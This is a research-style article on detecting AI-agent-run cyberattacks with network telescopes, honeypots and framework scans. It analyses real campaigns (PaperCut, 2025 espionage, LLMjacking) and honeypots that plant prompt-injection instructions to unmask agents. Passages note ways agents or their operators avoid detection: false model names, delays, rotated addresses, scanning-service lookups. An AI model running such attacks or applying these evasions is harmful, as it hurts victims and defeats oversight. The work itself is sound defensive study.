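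Combining data from many such networks is difficult in practice. Tanveer and colleagues had the border router forward traffic sent to the unused subnets of live networks, and the size of the resulting telescope changed whenever the network assigned or released addresses. The method also needs access to live networks, whose owners are often reluctant to share traffic for privacy reasons.

A small company could adapt the method of Ferrero and colleagues, who tested how many silent addresses the method needs. They found that it still worked reasonably well with a /20, or 4,096 addresses, but that with a /21 the number of sources that looked informed only by chance rose sharply.

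### Who compiles the lists

Defenders of large telescopes can reply that broad sweeps take few resources and still happen. In the 2018 CDN data, two thirds of scan packets came from full or random sweeps. An address at UCSD received about 3,100 packets a day then, and about 7,800 a day at the rate Degen and colleagues measured in April 2025. Shodan and Censys also sweep the internet to build their target lists, and an informed scanner depends on another machine's scans to find its targets. A telescope can record all of this scanning.

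The reply is right about the sweeps, which are useful evidence. A sudden rise in scans for one program may give its users warning of attacks, including attacks by people or agents who never scan. But the reply doesn't hold for every target list, since anyone can compile one from DNS or certificate logs without sweeping any addresses.

It is also hard to tell from a recorded sweep who will use the results. Ferrero and colleagues found only 192 pairs of scanning and connecting machines among tens of thousands of candidates. Their method was deliberately strict, but it also needed a block of addresses that answered, and a silent telescope doesn't answer. Sweeps by commercial services are even harder to link to a particular user, because one sweep serves thousands of customers. An agent that asks Censys for every exposed server of a certain kind sends nothing to unused addresses, and Censys would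 have carried out the sweep anyway.

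## What known AI-run campaigns would have shown a telescope

Security companies have published detailed accounts of several attacks in which AI agents carried out much of the operation. None of the companies' investigations depended on a passive telescope. But the accounts often describe how the attackers found their targets and which addresses they used, which is enough to estimate what traffic would have reached dark address space.

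### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes print-management software that many schools run on their own servers. On 27 August 2026 the company disclosed two flaws that, used together, let an outsider run commands on such a server. Four days later an operator set AI agents to work on them. GreyNoise, a company that runs a worldwide network of decoy sensors, describes the operator as probably Russian-speaking and counts at least 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The operator ran hundreds of agents in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, but with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

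GreyNoise's timeline starts at 14:44 UTC on 31 August, when the operator created a workspace and downloaded the PaperCut software. A first list of suspected vulnerable servers existed by 15:18. At 16:09 the agents finished a checking tool, which identified 462 potentially vulnerable servers 18 seconds later, and by 16:26 the list had grown to 1,005 addresses. The first break-in at a real organisation, in Australia, came just under four hours after the start. At 07:00 the next day the operator refined the list with results from Netlas, a commercial scanning service, and at 08:30 launched the full campaign. The agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

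Netlas may have supplied only a small part of the list. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files recovered from the operator's server, including a master list of 4,107 addresses and a list of 57 labelled "netlas", 26 of them new. The files don't show where the master list came from, so the operator could in principle have built it by scanning.

The timing makes a fresh scan unlikely. A scanner would have to send about 2.1 million probes a second to sweep all of IPv4 in the 34 minutes before the first list appeared, and Griffioen and colleagues found very few scanners that exceed 100,000. At that rate, the sweep would take 12 hours. The checking tool could not have found 462 PaperCut servers in 18 seconds by trying random addresses, so it must have started from a list. Blackpoint Cyber also found inventories of more than 15,000 address-and-port pairs, compiled from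 CSV and JSON files, formats in which scanning services commonly export results. The operator could still have taken the addresses from its own earlier scans.

### What PaperCut would have sent to unused addresses

If every address on the lists belonged to a live server, the attack itself sent nothing to dark address space, however many attempts it made. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, which the security company Hunt.io published in October 2026, reports 2,165 logged attempts, and the operator's retry program allowed up to 100 rounds. Even 100 attempts on each of the 517 servers that the operator loaded into the attack program on 1 September would reach only 517 addresses. If some entries were outdated, the attack might have sent a few stray packets to a telescope.

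By contrast, one full IPv4 sweep of a single port would send about 12.6 million packets to the /9 and /10 blocks that contain the UCSD telescope, about 10.9 million of them to addresses it monitors. Even a partial search would be obvious. If the 4,107 addresses on the master list were all the PaperCut servers on the internet, a random search would take about a million probes to find each one, and about 2,650 of those probes would reach the telescope.

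Breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds is very fast for an intruder, but it takes few packets compared with a scan. Masscan running at 100,000 probes a second sends 2.6 million in the same time, of which the UCSD telescope would receive about 6,600.

A telescope may still have recorded a rise in traffic to PaperCut's default port, 9191, in late August. Other attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and a newly disclosed flaw usually attracts scanners for a few weeks. An analyst who later read about the agents could easily attribute the rise to them, although they may have contributed none of it.

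A telescope was more likely to have picked up the operator's activity before the campaign. GreyNoise had been tracking the operator's main address since early July, when attacks from it targeted systems made by Palo Alto, Citrix, SonicWall and other vendors. *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (The Hacker News, 2026) also links the address to port scanning and password guessing in the weeks before the campaign. Some of those probes may have been broad enough to reach a telescope. GreyNoise's sightings don't settle this, because its sensors respond to incoming traffic and so could be on target lists.

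UCSD archives its raw packets, so its researchers could search those from July and August for this one address. They wouldn't need the usual threshold of 25 contacted addresses because they would already know the source, and even a few SYN packets would be informative. A match would show that the address had scanned broadly, but not that AI agents ran the scans. The earliest project files that Blackpoint Cyber recovered are from 31 August, and nobody has published evidence that agents ran the July probes.

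### Hundreds of agents behind two addresses

GreyNoise lists two source addresses for the campaign but notes that its list of indicators isn't exhaustive. The machine at the first address orchestrated the attack and took part in it. The machine at the second only carried out attacks, and the operator opened hundreds of SSH sessions to it when the campaign began. Hunt.io searched for other machines with the same certificates and file names, and traced the exposed tools to a single orchestration host.

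Even if the agents had scanned at random, a telescope would have recorded one or two busy sources. The traffic would also have looked like that of an ordinary multi-threaded program, because the agents had built one. Blackpoint Cyber found that fixed code handled the 200 parallel connections, the country filters and the retries. The agents worked out why things failed, changed the code and decided which servers to try next.

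Investigators learned of this because the operator mistakenly left a file directory open to anyone. Blackpoint Cyber found the directory while responding to an attack on a PaperCut server, when it traced the activity to the main address. The directory contained progress notes written from the viewpoint of an assistant, including one about a long scan "interrupted by user". The notes listed adding a lighter first check and shortening the connection timeouts as next steps. Hunt.io found three open directories at the same address, one of which contained standing instructions for the agent. GreyNoise's timeline likewise includes events inside the workspace, such as a request for permission to continue, that nobody could reconstruct from scan packets.

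Blackpoint Cyber cautions that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation", and the files don't show that an agent made every decision. A person interrupted the assistant at least once, but the checks on the candidate servers still come close to AI-run scanning as defined here, because the notes show the assistant planning the next round of probes.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

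In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack organisations around the world. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* puts the number of targets at 30. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), and the attackers succeeded in a few cases.

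*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The group connected open-source tools to the agent so that Claude could run them and act on the results. Claude carried out reconnaissance as well as break-ins, so at least some of the scanning was AI-run.

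Very little of that scanning would have reached a large telescope. Even if each of the 30 organisations owned a /16 and the agent probed every address once, it would have sent only about two million probes. Two million probes sent to random addresses would deliver around 5,000 packets to UCSD, though these would all have gone to the 30 organisations' networks. Many would have reached unused addresses there, where a sensor could have raised an alarm. But the sensor would have recorded packets from standard tools, with nothing to distinguish Claude from a person using the same machine.

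Anthropic found the campaign as the model's provider. A provider can examine the requests sent to its model and the commands the model returns, so it doesn't need to infer an agent's involvement from packets. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Telescope operators can't easily check their archives against the later analysis by Guru and colleagues, because it describes accounts and techniques and uses anonymised data.

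Provider monitoring also has a gap. The PaperCut operator used OpenAI's harness with a model OpenAI did not make, so OpenAI's monitoring of its own models would not have covered the agents' requests. If an operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider receives the requests.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop capabilities such as malware, while only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about. Still, it suggests that much AI-related attack traffic comes from programs that a model wrote and a person then ran, which isn't AI-run scanning.

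### An agent that looks for exposed language models

A telescope would have had the best chance of detecting the agent that Symantec's Threat Hunter Team disclosed on 21 October 2026, in research by Priti More and Susmit Yenkar. The agent looks for language models left open to the internet and uses them to plan further attacks at the owner's expense, a practice called LLMjacking.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that Symantec captured an AI agent's full prompt in the summer of 2026, using a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators had mistaken the honeypot for a working model and sent it instructions to scan for new targets, break into them and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The prompt came with about 74 tools, some for scanning the whole internet.

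The honeypot didn't run any of the tools. Symantec therefore documented instructions to scan, while the scanning itself has to be inferred.

Exposed models are common enough to make a broad search worthwhile. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries and 4,032 separately managed networks. If all of them were online at once, about one IPv4 address in 24,500 would be an exposed Ollama server. The proportion at any moment is lower because the count includes every host seen during the study. A random search would send the UCSD telescope at least 62 packets on average for each server it found.

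The size of the trace depends mostly on the tool the agent picks. The table gives the expected number of packets at the three large telescopes if the agent searches port 11434, Ollama's default.

| How the agent searches | UCSD | Merit | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks a scanning service for known servers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It tries one random address in each of 100,000 steps | 254 | 11 | 1.5 |
| It launches one full IPv4 sweep | 10.9 million | 476,000 | 66,300 |

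At five seconds a step, the 100,000 single probes would take almost six days and find about four servers. That is too slow for the usual rule to count the source as a scanner. An agent with a fast scanner has little reason to work this way, because it can launch a full sweep in a single step. That sweep would be obvious at any of the telescopes.

An agent looking for exposed models may not need to scan at all. SentinelLABS worked with Censys to map Ollama hosts, and Sysdig, a cloud security company, mentions a similar survey based on Shodan. An agent with access to Censys or Shodan could start from a list of these hosts. It could also scan only cloud providers' addresses, which would avoid the telescopes and perhaps let it find exposed models sooner.

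The sources of such scans would be hard to connect. The hijacked model only plans the attack, and the operator's own software runs the scanner, so the packets don't come from the model's address. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the honeypot received a second request from a different, rotated address a day after the prompt arrived. If the operators rotate their scanning addresses too, a telescope would record one search as scans from several unrelated sources.

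Even the 10.9 million packets would not reveal an agent, because a botnet looking for free computing power could send them too. Symantec's honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them attempts to find models, use stolen keys or read configuration files. Only the captured prompt showed that an agent was behind one of them. In January 2026, Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* reported about 80,000 requests from an earlier campaign to map exposed models. Those requests show that someone was compiling a target list, which an ordinary script can do.

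Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs' honeypots caught three operators using the decoys as the model behind their attack tools. Sysdig observed another on 12 June. As in Symantec's case, the decoys received requests meant for a model, which unused addresses can't collect.

### How the known cases came to light

Other campaigns from 2026 fit the same pattern. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking operator who directed a DeepSeek model through Telegram messages. The agent found its own targets by querying FOFA, a scanning service similar to Shodan. A telescope would have recorded none of this target selection, though it is among the clearest examples on record of an AI agent deciding what to probe.

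Once an agent is inside a network, its scans may never cross the public internet. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, also from Hunt.io, describes an agent that listed the ministry's hosts and went through their files. The evidence, including the agent's logs, was again in open directories, which Hunt.io archived between 9 and 13 July 2026. CloudSEK found another operator's agent transcripts and reconnaissance data on a server whose home folder anyone could browse.

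An agent can also hide its address without controlling a botnet. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that AI agents sent requests to their targets through a public third-party service.

These cases are a skewed sample of AI-run attacks. Investigators know about them because an operator left files exposed, used a model whose provider was watching, or sent a prompt to a decoy. The sample misses more careful operators. It probably also misses some agents that sweep the whole internet, because their packets would have reached the telescopes but nobody could have recognised them as an agent's. The cases show that agents can attack on a large scale without scanning unused addresses, but not how often they do.

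In the table below, "documented" means investigators reported the evidence directly, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the attackers chose their targets.

| Campaign | Likely trace in dark address space | Actual source of the AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut attacks, August–September 2026 | None or a few stray packets (inferred) | Agent instructions and progress notes in open directories, reported by Blackpoint Cyber and Hunt.io (documented) |
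| Earlier probing from the main PaperCut address, July–August 2026 | Possible, if the probing was broad (inferred) | No published evidence that agents ran it |
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | None at the large telescopes; many probes to unused addresses inside the targets' networks if the agent scanned them fully (inferred) | Anthropic's monitoring of its own accounts (documented) |
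| Agent seeking exposed models, 2026 | Anything from no packets to 10.9 million at UCSD per port swept (inferred) | The prompt sent to Symantec's honeypot (documented) |
| Thai finance ministry, July 2026 | None from scanning inside the ministry's network (inferred) | Agent logs in open directories, reported by Hunt.io (documented) |

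## How sensors that reply identify AI agents

A silent telescope never receives the prompts and logs that exposed the agents in these campaigns, but a sensor that replies can collect other evidence. A reactive telescope receives the sender's first data, and a honeypot also collects logins and commands. In a longer exchange, the honeypot can record which options the sender picks, how it reacts to errors and what it writes when a form requires text.

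An agent's first steps mainly identify its scanning tool. The test agents in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) always began with an Nmap port scan and then concentrated on the service they judged most likely to be vulnerable. That choice came from the model, and a sensor can record it only if the sensor appears to offer several services.

### The first data after a handshake

React2Shell is a flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites use to build pages on the server. It lets an outsider run code on that server by sending a specially written web request. The developers disclosed it on 3 December 2025. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) used two telescopes, one of 511 addresses and one of 124, to measure the attacks that followed.

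Both telescopes complete the TCP handshake and record the incoming packets for five seconds, but run no services. The handshake confirms that the source address is genuine, because a sender using a forged address would not normally receive the reply it has to acknowledge. The team reassembled and decoded each request, and counted it as a React2Shell attack only if it contained three features the exploit needs, including a reference in React's own data format.

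The first attack arrived on 5 December, and the same source reached the second telescope about five minutes later. The larger telescope recorded 735 attacking sources that month and up to 88,197 attack connections a day. One source made 169,301 connections, roughly a sixth of the month's total. A passive telescope would have received only SYN packets from these sources, mostly to common web ports, so the sources would have been indistinguishable from other web scanners.

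The requests also contained addresses of servers that the attackers used later in the attack. Singh and colleagues found that scanners in different countries often relied on the same few servers. Data like this can link sources that have nothing in common at the packet level.

The study did not try to identify AI agents, and its method would not do so, because an agent that runs a published exploit sends the same request as a script that runs it. The recorded attacks also came largely from broad scanning. The median source reached 32 of the 511 addresses, which would take a scanner picking addresses at random about 270 million attempts.

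An encrypted web connection reveals a little more about the client. Right after the TCP handshake, the client sends a message listing the encryption methods it supports, and the list depends on the client's software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses this message, together with web headers and behaviour in the browser, to distinguish web agents. But *FP-Agent* (2026), which compared seven browsing agents with human users, found that browser fingerprints help little when several agents use the same browser. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements worked better, but a telescope can't record them. An attacking agent that sends its requests with curl, a standard command-line program, likewise has the same fingerprint as other users of that version.

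### Palisade's embedded instructions

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) described one of the first decoys built to detect AI agents. Reworr and Volkov worked at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, and modified Cowrie, a widely used SSH honeypot. They used prompt injection, placing instructions addressed to a language model in the honeypot's login banner, some files and the output of common commands.

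One instruction was to enter a made-up command, cat8193. Another was to include a key with the command, the name of the first US president. A script working through a fixed list of commands would not enter "cat8193 /Washington". If a visitor did, the decoy displayed a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, which might reveal the agent's prompt. This request came second because attempts to extract the prompt had succeeded less often in tests.

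The honeypot ran on only ten addresses. A random scanner would need about 430 million probes on average to reach one of them, so the team listed the addresses on Shodan and Censys and gave them sensitive-looking domain names.

| Count published | Interactions | Possible agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, after a few weeks | 813,202 | 6 | not given |
| After three months | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
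| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

Palisade Research classed an attempt as a possible agent if it followed an embedded instruction, and as a confirmed agent if it also replied quickly. The three-month count comes from Palisade's account of the project, and the latest count comes from its online dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*. The dashboard's 14 possible agents are 14 attempts from seven addresses. Two nearly consecutive addresses account for six of the attempts, so there may have been only a handful of operators.

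The counts are weak evidence of how common agents are now, because current models are better at recognising embedded instructions and an agent that ignores them isn't counted. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard injection that asked agents to report their model. None of the 30 runs produced the true name, but the agents sent 27 responses, some of them empty or with a made-up name, so an injection can still reveal that an agent is present.

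### What reply times can separate

Palisade's test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically replied within about 1.5 seconds (1.7 in a later version of the paper). Most ordinary bots also replied that fast, because a script can send its next command immediately. Reworr and Volkov found that about 96% of all interactions with the public honeypot took place within 1.5 seconds. Even if every agent were that fast, a fast reply would multiply the odds that a visitor is an agent by only 1/0.96, or about 1.04.

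Reply time helps to separate agents from people, who need longer to read an unexpected instruction and type an answer. Palisade Research used such instructions to rule out scripts and reply time to rule out people. One visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Palisade thought it was probably a person. By comparison, a confirmed agent averaged 1.6 seconds.

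The speed test may no longer work on current agents. Pasquini and colleagues published the start of a run in which the model Kimi-K3 had to write short texts for a decoy. Most requests in that excerpt came about four to nine seconds apart, so the agent would look more like a person by Palisade's standard.

Agent operators can also add delays deliberately. Palisade Research argues that this would make agents less effective for mass hacking because each target would take longer. Delays slow an operator less if it runs hundreds of agents at once, as in the PaperCut campaign, because the others keep working while one waits.

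### Services that require informative input

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys in which an agent must reveal information to get something it wants. They call these decoys shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which the way people pronounced "shibboleth" showed where they came from. The defender sees only the agent's requests and commands, not its prompt or reasoning.

One trap poses as a server that holds passwords and keys for a group of substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. To get the keys, a visitor has to state which model it uses and then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the planned change.

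Each point where a visitor supplies input is called a gate. Let c be a configuration, meaning a model and its harness, and let g(A_c) be the probability distribution of the inputs that an agent with this configuration gives at gate g. The discriminative power of the gate is

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))]

where the average E is over pairs of different configurations. TV is the total variation distance, which for two distributions P and Q is

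TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, suppose one model tries the username "root" 90% of the time and "admin" 10%, while another tries "root" 60% of the time and "admin" 40%. The distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If both models are equally likely beforehand, the best guess of which model sent a single username is right with probability (1 + 0.3)/2, or 65%.

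Because δ is an average, it can be high even when two configurations are indistinguishable. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so if 104 pairs never overlapped and one pair behaved identically, δ would still be 0.99.

The true distributions are unknown, so Pasquini and colleagues used trial attacks to estimate how well each trap worked. A second AI system tried to sort the records by configuration, and a third revised the trap in response. The trials used the five hardest to identify of the 15 models that the team later used for its main results. The results therefore don't show how well the traps would work on models that weren't used to design them.

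### Names and writing style

The simplest evidence is the agent's own statement. The MCP trap refuses a connection until the visitor enters a model name in the required format. Its error message describes what is missing but never gives an example, because agents tend to copy examples.

Agents often give false names first, usually those of retired models. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models at some point gave their name as an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six false names before its own. Pasquini and colleagues therefore use the first name that has the right format, refers to a language model and is not on a list of commonly borrowed names. This identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when using the first name given. The rule can wrongly reject the true name of an old open-weight model if that name is on the list, since operators can keep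 running such models indefinitely.

If an agent gives no usable name, the system relies on its writing. It breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters, gives more weight to unusual ones and averages the result into a fingerprint f. For each known model m, it has a template T_m made the same way from earlier runs. It chooses the model with the largest value of

cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

where μ is the average fingerprint. The cosine is 1 when two fingerprints differ from the average in exactly the same direction.

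The team ran attacks with seven goals, such as stealing data or gaining access quietly. The table gives the share of runs in which each kind of evidence identified the right model. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol agents use to communicate with one another.

| Evidence | MCP trap | A2A trap | SSH trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing style | 45% | 54% | not tested |
| Both | 91% | 92% | not tested |

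Writing style identifies the model more often than guessing among 15 models, which would be right 7% of the time. But most of the 90% accuracy comes from agents giving their own names, and the text adds only two or three percentage points. An operator can remove most of that evidence by telling the agent to give a false name.

Combined accuracy stayed at 90% to 92% when the team tested agents with a harness or type of task that was absent from the training data. Accuracy based on writing style alone was less stable, falling from 45% to 36% on the MCP trap when the tasks were unfamiliar.

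### Timeouts and hidden passwords

Harnesses are harder to recognise from text, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for differences in how they process information. Their trap for identifying harnesses imitates a control system for a group of servers. Its log contains a password and two access tokens, and some harnesses hide part of such secrets before the model receives them. Hermes Agent hides both tokens but not the password. OpenClaw hides the password and one of the tokens, while OpenCode and Claude Code hide nothing. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened token, the form of the token shows which harness shortened it.

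The trap also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses end a slow command after a fixed time, and others let it run while the model continues with something else. A connection that closes after 30 seconds, for instance, points to one particular harness. This timing is more useful evidence than reply speed because it depends on limits written into the harness, which differ between programs. Finally, the trap records whether several requests overlap or arrive one after another.

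The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. They were always right when the evidence was firm, but it was firm in only 44% of runs. The other correct answers relied on weaker signs that the model, and not just the harness, could have produced, for example by setting its own time limit.

The experiment was small. The published percentages correspond to 72 runs, of which the rules classified 66 correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is roughly 83% to 96%. Claude Code was the harness in 27 runs, all with Claude Opus 5, so traits of the model could have helped to identify the harness. Without those runs, accuracy was 89%.

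### Unknown agents and ordinary visitors

A classifier's reported accuracy depends on which candidates the researchers allow. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of browsing agents, distinguishes closed-set identification, where the visitor must be one of the known agents, from open-set identification, where the classifier also has to recognise when a visitor is none of them.

Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, had higher accuracy than the Shibboleth traps, but in a narrower test. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it uses the shell commands an agent enters on a honeypot and names the right model family in 98% of sessions. The test covered a single hacking exercise and a closed set of seven models, one per family, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. Trace therefore didn't have to distinguish close relatives such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, both among the 15 models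 in the Shibboleth test. It also doesn't try to identify the harness.

Pasquini and colleagues call their writing classifier open-set because adding a model requires only a few new sample runs and no retraining. But it always chooses the nearest known model, so it would misidentify a new model until someone adds it. Names that agents state themselves don't have this limitation. In a small trial on the public internet, a trap identified an agent this way as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the experiments. Nobody outside the operation could verify this identification.

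The harness rules can also cover programs other than the four tested, because the team wrote them after reading the source code of about twenty. If the evidence fits only untested harnesses, the system reports those as candidates instead of choosing a tested one.

None of the accuracy figures measure how well the traps distinguish agents from people and scripts, because every run involved an agent. *Known By Their Actions* likewise assumes that the visitor is already known to be an automated agent. A visitor that writes three suitable documents within a minute is very likely using a language model. But a classifier for shell commands would also assign a model family to an ordinary script, unless it had an option to reject the script. At a telescope, where nearly all visitors are scripts, such errors could easily outnumber the correct identifications.

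Pasquini and colleagues left the analysis of raw packets for future work. They expect packets to be especially helpful for identifying the harness, but say that a reliable test would need more varied machines and locations. Their agents all attacked from the same kind of Linux container on a private network, so a classifier trained on those packets might learn features of the laboratory. Its accuracy in the laboratory would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the traffic a telescope receives.

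### Which methods would work across many addresses

A reactive telescope could use the simpler methods on a /16 block, but the longer exchanges require too much work to offer to every visitor.

| Method | What the sensor has to do | Use across a /16 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the first data | Complete the handshake | Already practical at this scale |
| Requesting a model name | Send a few fixed error messages | Probably practical |
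| Embedded instructions | Imitate a login and some commands | Practical for selected visitors |
| Harness timeouts | Keep requests open for 150 seconds | Practical for selected visitors |
| Analysing commands or writing | Maintain a believable exchange, often for minutes | Practical for selected visitors |

Requesting a model name is the most promising addition. In one example, an agent sent the MCP trap an empty opening request, received an error message and returned two seconds later with its model's name. The trap needed only a fixed message and a check on the format of the answer, not a language model. Many scanners would never answer, and a telescope could ignore them.

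Holding requests open takes more resources. SURF's telescope, about the size of a /16, receives an average of 6,900 packets a second. If each packet opened a connection that lasted 150 seconds, about a million would be open at any time. The number would be far lower if the telescope held open only the requests of visitors who had already answered an earlier message.

Cost is the main obstacle to decoys that use a language model to write their replies. If only 1% of the packets at SURF led to a request that needed such a reply, the telescope would have to make about 6 million model calls a day. *Honeyval* (2026) found that these decoys held most AI hacking agents longer than a rule-based decoy did, and on average cost less to run than the attacking agent. That comparison doesn't apply to scripts, which cost almost nothing to run. An agent can also write a short program that sends many requests,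 and the decoy would have to make a separate model call for each one.

*HydraPoT* (2026) reduces the cost by dividing the work. It passes commands to an ordinary Cowrie honeypot, a small local model or a more powerful cloud model, and keeps a shared record of the session so that their answers stay consistent. A telescope could similarly complete every handshake, send a fixed message to visitors whose first request suits the decoy, and forward to a full decoy only those that respond sensibly. The Shibboleth traps already run as central services, so thousands of addresses could in principle share one.

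This would make the traps much easier to reach by chance. A random scanner looking for the right service would need about 430 million probes on average to find one of Palisade's ten addresses, but only about 65,500 to reach a /16. An operator would still have to vary the decoys, since thousands of identical servers would be easy to recognise as fake.

Believable replies could also put the telescope on target lists. If an address only completes the handshake, a scanning service can record that the port is open but not which program is running there, so an agent that asks the service for PaperCut servers would not receive that address. If the telescope returned a convincing PaperCut login page, the service might list it, and an agent that never scans at random could then connect to it.

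## Identifying the software and machines behind an address

Researchers can study what a visitor sends and also check what is running at the address it came from. Several organisations regularly connect to every IPv4 address and record which programs answer. If such a scan finds an AI attack program at an address, and a sensor recorded packets from that address on the same day, the program may have sent them. Matching the two records doesn't require the visitor to name its model or follow an instruction, so even a telescope that never replies can supply the packet records.

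### Matching attackers to exposed frameworks

*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), from Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans for insecure servers, describes daily scans for 15 AI attack frameworks. These frameworks are software that AI models use to break into computer systems. Anyone can install them, and some operators leave theirs open to the internet.

The scans compare each server's reply with signatures, patterns typical of one product. According to Shadowserver's *INFO* (2021), a guide to its reports on identified devices, the resulting label depends only on what is publicly reachable. Shadowserver also runs a worldwide network of honeypots. When a labelled address attacks one, Shadowserver adds the label to its record of the attack.

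On 23 November 2026 the scans found about 4,200 exposed frameworks, nearly half of them in Asia and over a third in North America. One framework, ARTEX, made up around 70% of the total on most days. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 addresses with a framework produced over 10,000 honeypot events.

Eighty is about 2% of 4,200. The true share is probably lower, because 4,200 is one day's count and other addresses will have run a framework earlier in the fortnight. So most exposed frameworks sent nothing to the honeypots from their own address. Some were probably idle, and others may have attacked only chosen targets or sent their traffic through another machine. A full IPv4 sweep would normally have reached the honeypots, so few of the frameworks could have launched one from the address where Shadowserver found them.

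The number of frameworks also doesn't reliably indicate the number of operators. On 23 November, the count for PentestCode tripled to over 600, which explains most of that day's rise in the total number of frameworks from just under 3,700. One operator might have started hundreds of copies, or the signature might have begun to match more of the existing copies.

### ARTEX and the counts of exposed consoles

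The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, describes ARTEX as an open-source framework whose agents turn a plain-language goal into commands. Its developer released it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available. The FBI says ARTEX has been used maliciously since at least August and links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people.

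ARTEX has no model of its own. Operators connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi or another model, so a scan that finds ARTEX identifies the harness but not the model. The FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common on consoles that attackers control. DeepSeek would therefore be the best guess for such a console, but the guess would be based only on other consoles that analysts had examined.

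Estimates of how many ARTEX consoles are exposed differ widely. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports a count from Censys. The FBI's figure is slightly higher but may not be independent, because its alert cites Censys research, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The largest figure comes from The Hacker News, as reported in *FBI* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), a news summary.

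| Reported by | Period | Exposed ARTEX instances |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Published 5 November 2026 | 1,465 |
| FBI | Early November | Over 1,600 |
| Shadowserver | 22 November | About 2,600 (70% of all frameworks found) |
| ThreatRoundup | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |

The last figure includes every console found over almost six months, so a console that moved to a new address may be included twice. Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. The gap between Censys and Shadowserver may reflect real growth, but the two organisations could also be using different signatures or checking different ports.

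All four counts omit operators who hide their consoles. The FBI expects the total to be much higher once systems behind firewalls and on private networks are included. An operator can hide a console with little more than a firewall rule that blocks everyone else, and the agents can still attack. The 80 addresses at Shadowserver's honeypots therefore come from a minority of operators who carelessly left their consoles exposed, and other operators may scan differently.

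### Other explanations for a match

A match shows only that a framework answered at an address and that traffic came from there. An ordinary scanner on the same machine may have sent the traffic, since someone who rents a server for hacking is likely to keep several tools on it. Other machines may share the address, or the server may have changed hands between the scan and the attack. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists 102 addresses associated with AI-enabled attacks and warns that cloud addresses on such lists may later belong to harmless services. Daily scans leave less time for an address to change hands.

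Some frameworks belong to security teams testing their own systems or a client's. Authorised tests have agreed targets, which are unlikely to include a stranger's honeypot. An address that attacks Shadowserver's honeypots is therefore less likely to belong to such a team than one that doesn't, although a tester might mistype an address range or try a new tool on the open internet.

To estimate how many matches occur by chance, researchers could pick a few ordinary servers from the same hosting company as each address with a framework and check how many also contacted the honeypots. If 1% did so over the same two weeks, about 42 of the 4,200 frameworks would match without an agent being involved, which is about half of the 80 matches found.

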